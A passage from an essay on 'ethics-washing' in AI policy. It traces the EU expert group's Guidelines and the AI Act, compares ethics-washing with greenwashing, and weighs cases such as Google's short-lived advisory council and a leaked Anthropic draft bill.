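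In those recommendations the group called on the EU to explore binding rules on the "critical concerns" and to consider mandatory traceability, auditing and advance checks for systems that significantly affect people's lives. Smuha takes this as proof that the two documents belong together. She also notes that the Commission never announced a moratorium on regulation, and that the group had no power to make law. The group had already changed the draft after many critics complained that it confused ethics with law. A small legal task force went through the text to remove any suggestion of ethics-washing, and the group made "lawful" a separate requirement from "ethical".

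Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, promised to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days. On 19 February 2020, the Commission instead published a White Paper, which sets out options for consultation. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, responded in Tagesspiegel Background with *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. They praised the plan to check AI systems before sale as the White Paper's strongest proposal, but objected to confining the checks to high-risk sectors because anything without a clear high-risk label could go unchecked. They also complained that the Commission had neither waited for the group's final results nor sent its members the paper. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

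This complaint differs from the one Metzinger made in 2019, when he accused people of using ethics to prevent legislation. Now the Commission was slowly moving towards legislation, and he and Coeckelbergh objected that it had left out the ethics.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after the Guidelines. It carried over five of the group's seven requirements and left out environmental and social well-being, among other things, as too vague for a legal act. Metzinger was still critical in his interview that July, saying that business representatives had stopped more serious ethical approaches early on and that large companies staged pseudo-debates to buy time. He also reported open threats to leave Europe if regulation began. If he is right about the threats, they show that companies opposed regulation, but a company that openly threatens to leave is not using ethics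 to hide its opposition.

The Act became law in 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They match the proposed red lines unevenly.

| Proposed red line | December 2018 draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | Fundamental ethical concerns; support for a binding international position | Not covered, since the Act exempts military uses |
| Scoring of citizens | Never systematic scoring by government; transparency and ideally an opt-out in limited uses | Banned for public and private bodies if it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
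| Automatic identification by face | Strong concerns unless existing law or core values clearly justify it | Police may not use it live in public places, with exceptions; many other uses remain legal |
| Covert AI | Developers should make sure that people know, or can find out | No ban, but providers must tell people they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious |

Citizen scoring is the closest match. Metzinger complained in 2021 that the bill excluded autonomous weapons in a single sentence, and the final Act excluded them too.

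Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A main reason it gave was that the technical standards companies needed were late, so companies can evidently get a delay proposed without a debate about ethics.

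These dates don't establish whether the Guidelines delayed the law or prepared it. The pause of 2018 and the two years before a bill are consistent with delay, while the five requirements that the Commission reused and the ban on social scoring are consistent with preparation. Both could be true. A new Commission took office in December 2019 and the pandemic followed within months, so a bill might have taken until 2021 even without the Guidelines. Settling the question would require knowing what Commission officials would have done without the expert group. Proving ethics-washing in Metzinger's sense would also require evidence of motive, such as a company's instructions to its representative or a Commission memo about putting off a bill. Metzinger's testimony about what people demanded in meetings is good evidence that they wanted weaker Guidelines, but much poorer evidence of their reasons.

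## How well the comparison with greenwashing holds

Six weeks after the Commission presented the Guidelines, Floridi split the ethics-washing charge into two, and modelled only the first, "ethics bluewashing", on greenwashing. It means making unsubstantiated or misleading claims about the ethics of a digital product, or taking superficial measures, to look more ethical than one is. Setting up a powerless advisory group can count as bluewashing. The second, "ethics lobbying", means exploiting ethics to delay, revise, replace or avoid "good and necessary legislation" or its enforcement.

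Ethics lobbying is close to what Metzinger meant, but Floridi's words "good and necessary" make the charge harder to prove, because an accuser has to show that the law was worth having. Under this definition, a firm that uses an ethics forum to hold off a badly drafted bill is not guilty of ethics lobbying. The remedies also differ. An employer may be able to use a certificate to check whether hiring software is as fair as its brochure claims, but certification doesn't help when parliament has shelved a bill. Floridi recommends transparency and education against bluewashing, and good legislation, enforcement and public exposure against ethics lobbying.

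Some philosophers have since defined ethics-washing as signalling about ethics combined with an act or an intention that does not match the signal. This usefully excludes plain wrongdoing, since a company that behaves badly and never mentions ethics is not ethics-washing. Although the definition includes intentions, its proponents judge companies by behaviour alone, because outsiders can observe what a company does but not what it intends. They had little scholarship to draw on. In April 2024 Web of Science, a large academic database, indexed only 20 English-language documents with the term in the title, abstract or keywords, and 15 of those defined it.

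This approach is sensible for someone investigating a company's ethics office, but it leaves out much of Wagner's and Metzinger's complaint, which can apply even to firms that keep every promise in their ethics codes.

*Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024) reviews the academic literature and identifies policymaking and regulation as one of its five main themes. Yet it describes ethics-washing as misleading communication that creates an impression of ethical AI when there is no substantive ethical theory, argument or application in place, or when no ethicists are involved. The expert group fits that description rather poorly because it included four philosophers, although Metzinger came to see the philosophers as a fig leaf.

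### What the two practices share

The most detailed comparison comes from scholars of business ethics, who use the term "machinewashing". They start with uncertain regulation, a shared cause that Delmas and Burbano had already made central to their account of greenwashing. A firm takes little legal risk in calling its software fair if no law defines fair software. In both cases, firms also want a better reputation, an advantage over competitors and public acceptance of their business.

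The practices also match closely. On both environmental issues and AI, firms can mislead with vague words, flattering images, omissions, symbolic gestures and covert lobbying. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, compares an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it to a sustainability pledge that leaves a company's practices unchanged.

The same business ethicists also list differences. AI has spread within a few years into hospitals, courtrooms and cars, and few organisations oversee it. Its harms are less visible, so a data leak attracts less attention than an oil spill. Even experts may not understand how a system works, an update can change it quickly, and it may do things its designers never planned.

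Most of these differences between ethics washing and greenwashing are differences of degree. Environmental deception can also involve hidden code. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. The shortage of watchdogs may partly reflect how new the field is.

Some scholars argue that machinewashing goes beyond greenwashing because companies can use it to prevent stricter regulation. But they also list covert lobbying as a type of greenwashing, and their examples include a company that presents a green image while lobbying against environmental legislation. These positions are hard to reconcile, and the history of the word "greenwash" supports counting such lobbying as greenwashing.

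### Greenwash as a political charge

Greenpeace published a book on greenwash a few days before the 1992 Earth Summit, a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Greenpeace's *Greenwash +20* (2012) recalls companies that advertised pristine waters while polluting them, and business leaders who banded together "to promote voluntary corporate responsibility while resisting all attempts to hold them responsible". The book therefore attacked both misleading claims and the avoidance of law.

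Kenny Bruno, a veteran of that campaign, makes the political charge more directly in CorpWatch's *The World of Greenwash*. He counts voluntary codes of conduct as greenwash, along with advertisements and corporate front groups, and argues that all of them aim to avoid national and international sanctions. This is very close to Wagner's argument that ethics had become the new self-regulation.

In *From Rio to Johannesburg*, Bruno and Karliner (2002) blame governments too, as Wagner does. In their account, governments at Rio let big business avoid a binding legal framework and chose a voluntary approach instead. They hold that greenwash matters in international politics as well as in advertising. But they also report that American and European governments, under pressure from the International Chamber of Commerce, weakened the Rio documents to keep them consistent with new trade agreements.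 Governments might have done that even without any corporate greenwash. Like Wagner, Bruno and Karliner show that binding rules were missing, but they don't show that professed good intentions were the reason.

The evidence from the chemical industry is better. Industry documents show that one of the main goals of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme on safety and the environment, was to pre-empt tighter regulation, according to IR Impact's *When corporations take credit for green deeds* (2018). Public statements suggest that American electric utilities and the Energy Department set up a scheme called Climate Challenge for the same reason. Metzinger's case lacks documents of this kind. The two schemes also count against Floridi's view that people could not easily defend ethics as an alternative to legislation on environmental matters, since two large industries had already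 tried something very similar.

Greenwashing may now seem to be only about claims because scholars narrowed the word. In *After greenwashing*, Bowen (2014) observes that the academic definition became more specific over twenty years. The comparison with ethics-washing is weaker under that narrower definition. Metzinger's charge is much closer to Greenpeace's attack on the Rio summit than to the complaint about the hotel towel card.

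Earlier campaigners against greenwashing were also accused of excusing consumers. Bruno and Karliner admit that consumers and governments are complicit in pollution, but reply that companies choose which technologies to develop and use political power to protect them. Harcourt refuses to treat consumers of AI as innocent. Alongside ethics-washing he describes "us-washing", in which people condemn AI in order to whitewash themselves. He once saw a note taped to a railway station cash register telling staff to smile when they gave change, and it doesn't surprise him that people who demand such smiles have also built chatbots that commiserate with the bereaved. His criticism is fair to people who enjoy the chatbots, but not to a job applicant rejected by software she never chose.

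### What measures "ethical"?

A more serious objection to the comparison is that people can measure emissions but have no instrument for measuring ethics. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's deception by testing its cars on the road, where they polluted far more than in the laboratory. To show that a firm was lying about its "ethical" hiring software, researchers would first have to agree on what to test.

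Suppose that 100 older and 100 younger people apply for jobs, and that 20 of the older applicants and 50 of the younger ones meet the requirements. Software that makes no mistakes selects those 20 and those 50. If the firm instead promises to select equal shares of both groups and takes 35 from each, it has to accept 15 older applicants who do not meet the requirements and turn away 15 younger ones who do. Anyone with the data can check either result exactly, but the data don't show which result the word "fair" in the brochure refers to.

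Green claims face the same difficulty when they cover more than one quantity. Gatti and colleagues describe how McDonald's replaced its recyclable plastic straws with paper ones that turned out not to be recyclable. Whether the change was green depends on how much weight one gives to recycling relative to reducing plastic. Even a claim with a number may be unclear. Adidas advertised a shoe as "50% recycled", and the French advertising authority objected partly because the phrase did not make clear whether half of the shoe came from recycled material.

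Researchers have not settled how to measure greenwashing either. *Measuring greenwashing* (Bernini, Giuliani and La Rosa, 2023) reviewed the empirical studies published in business and accounting journals from 1990 to 2022. It found that very few quantified greenwashing, and that those that did mainly measured whether people perceived it. Several papers used the word in their title or keywords but mentioned it only once or twice in the text, which the reviewers saw as an attempt to attract attention.

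The objection that ethical claims are harder to test than green ones compares a general ethical claim with a specific green one. "Ethical" and "green" are equally vague, but the claim that a system "selects equal shares of older and younger applicants" is as testable as a figure for exhaust emissions. The two fields still differ, because environmental regulators have had decades to agree on units and test procedures, while some of the wrongs people attribute to AI, such as manipulation or disrespect for human dignity, have no accepted unit.

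An accuser can avoid much of this problem by holding a firm to its own commitments. Showing that an advertised ethics board has never met, for example, requires no theory of ethics. Those who judge ethics-washing by behaviour add that a firm advertising its ethics should tell outsiders who ask how it carries out its principles. They treat a refusal as evidence against the firm, though not as proof. However, this method favours firms that make vague commitments, because it is harder to show that a firm has failed to "care about fairness" than that it has broken a promise to test for age bias every three months.

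### The law on green claims and AI claims

Vagueness can also be a legal defence. According to NRDC, when the bottled-water company BlueTriton was sued over its green image, its lawyers argued that its claim to be "a guardian of sustainable resources" was "vague and hyperbolic" and therefore "non-actionable puffery", meaning a boast too vague to sue over.

The EU has tightened its rules on green claims. Under a directive adopted in 2024, which applies from 27 September 2026, traders may not call a product "eco-friendly" to consumers unless they can show recognised excellent environmental performance. They also may not call a product climate-neutral on the basis of carbon offsets. A sustainability label must be based on a certification scheme or come from a public authority. A separate proposal, which would have required independent checks before firms made green claims, stalled in June 2025.

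American law is looser. In its Green Guides, revised in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advises companies against unqualified claims such as "eco-friendly". The guides are not binding, so the FTC instead enforces the general ban on deceptive practices on which they are based.

Neither the EU nor the United States has a comparable list for "ethical", "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI, but general law on deception can work well against specific claims. In December 2024 the FTC used this law against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face-recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for the claim, and IntelliVision accepted an order requiring it to support such claims with proper testing. This was ethics-washing in the sense of making a misleading claim. IntelliVision would probably have faced much less legal risk if it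 had only called its software "responsible".

Companies can face legal trouble even for using the word "responsibly" in environmental advertising. In March 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that the airline KLM had misled customers, partly through vague environmental claims in advertising that included its "Fly Responsibly" campaign.

The EU's rule on labels may also cover some AI products, because it applies to labels about social as well as environmental characteristics. A company that designs its own "ethical AI" badge and puts it on a consumer app could well be breaking the rule. Such a badge is almost exactly the meaningless kitemark that Harcourt objects to. But the rule protects consumers, so it may not cover hiring software, which firms sell to employers.

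None of this law addresses the use of ethics as a substitute for regulation. A firm may lawfully publish an accurate ethics code and tell legislators that the code makes a statute unnecessary.

### When a voluntary code does harm

The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) studied firms that regulate themselves to stop the public from campaigning for a law. To illustrate their argument with invented numbers, suppose a law on hiring software is worth 100 to the public, and a campaign that is sure to win it costs 30, for a gain of 70. The firms offer a code worth 71. The public does slightly better by accepting the code and dropping the campaign, and the firms presumably prefer the code to the law, since they offered it. Firms can therefore use a voluntary code to deliberately prevent a law without leaving anybody worse off.

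If the code looks as if it is worth 71 but is really worth 20, the public still drops the campaign and gets 20 instead of 70, a loss of 50. In this case, the substitution is harmful because the claim is misleading.

Firms that regulate themselves under threat of legislation can make real changes. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that American firms reduced their toxic releases more when membership was higher. But when the threat is weak, campaigners can end up with a weak code even if nobody lies to them. If the campaign for the hiring law had only an even chance of success, its expected value would be 50 minus the cost of 30, or 20, so a code worth 21 would be enough to stop it.

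The example also treats the public as one person. A code worth 71 in total might be worth nothing to older applicants, who would have gained most from the law. Firms can also abandon a code once the campaign ends, whereas repealing a law takes a vote in parliament. Careful campaigners would allow for that risk when valuing the code, but not all campaigners can judge it well. An honest code can harm people in these ways, so the misleading claim is not always essential. But an accuser needs to identify who lost and how, because replacing a law with a code does not prove that anyone did.

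### Four hard cases

In 2019 Google announced an outside council to consider some of the hardest questions under its AI principles, including face recognition. The members were unpaid, they were to meet four times a year, and Google's developers could ignore their advice. One test of an ethics body's power is whether closing it would seriously disrupt the company's work. The council would almost certainly have failed that test even if Google had not dissolved it after nine days. But a powerless body is misleading only if the company implies that it has power, and Google did call this one advisory. The charge that Google misled people is plausible if the announcement led them to expect the council to have real influence over products. There is much less support for the charge that the council was a substitute for law, since critics mainly objected to its members and its weakness and did not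 accuse it of holding up a bill. Giving the council more power would not have settled the matter, because even a powerful ethics office can waive its own rules when a deadline is close.

A firm that keeps to its ethics code but lobbies against a law is harder to judge. The World's Magali (Maggie) Delmas describes "talking green while lobbying brown" as a form of greenwashing, in which companies advertise their good deeds while "hiding their efforts to block progress". This misleads people because the lobbying is hidden. If the firm publishes its position on the bill, people can see what it is doing, even if they think it is wrong. The firm is using ethics as a substitute for law if it tells legislators that its code makes the law unnecessary, but arguing that the law would cost too much is ordinary lobbying.

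A ministry that publishes ethics guidelines marked "non-binding" on the cover doesn't mislead anyone about their legal status. It may still be ethics-washing in the other sense if it published them to delay a bill. Commercial greenwashing is a poor comparison here because the ministry has nothing to sell. The Rio summit is a better one because governments there could choose between binding and voluntary rules. If the ministry has no power to propose a law and nobody else is preparing one, its guidelines may be better than none.

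Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, circulated a draft AI bill confidentially in the US Congress until Politico published it in October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

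A weak bill is still a proposal for binding law, so the draft is not ethics washing in the plain sense of offering ethics as a substitute for law. It could fit Floridi's broader idea of ethics lobbying, which includes revising legislation, if Anthropic used its reputation for safety to win support for weaker rules. Showing that would require evidence of how the company presented the bill to legislators. Showing that it misled the public would require comparing the draft with what it was saying publicly about regulation at the time. Keeping the draft confidential is not enough to show deception, because companies and campaign groups often show legislators drafts in private. A company would be misleading people if it publicly demanded strict oversight while privately working for something weaker, but not if it openly preferred the weaker bill, perhaps because it thought Congress would pass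 nothing stronger.
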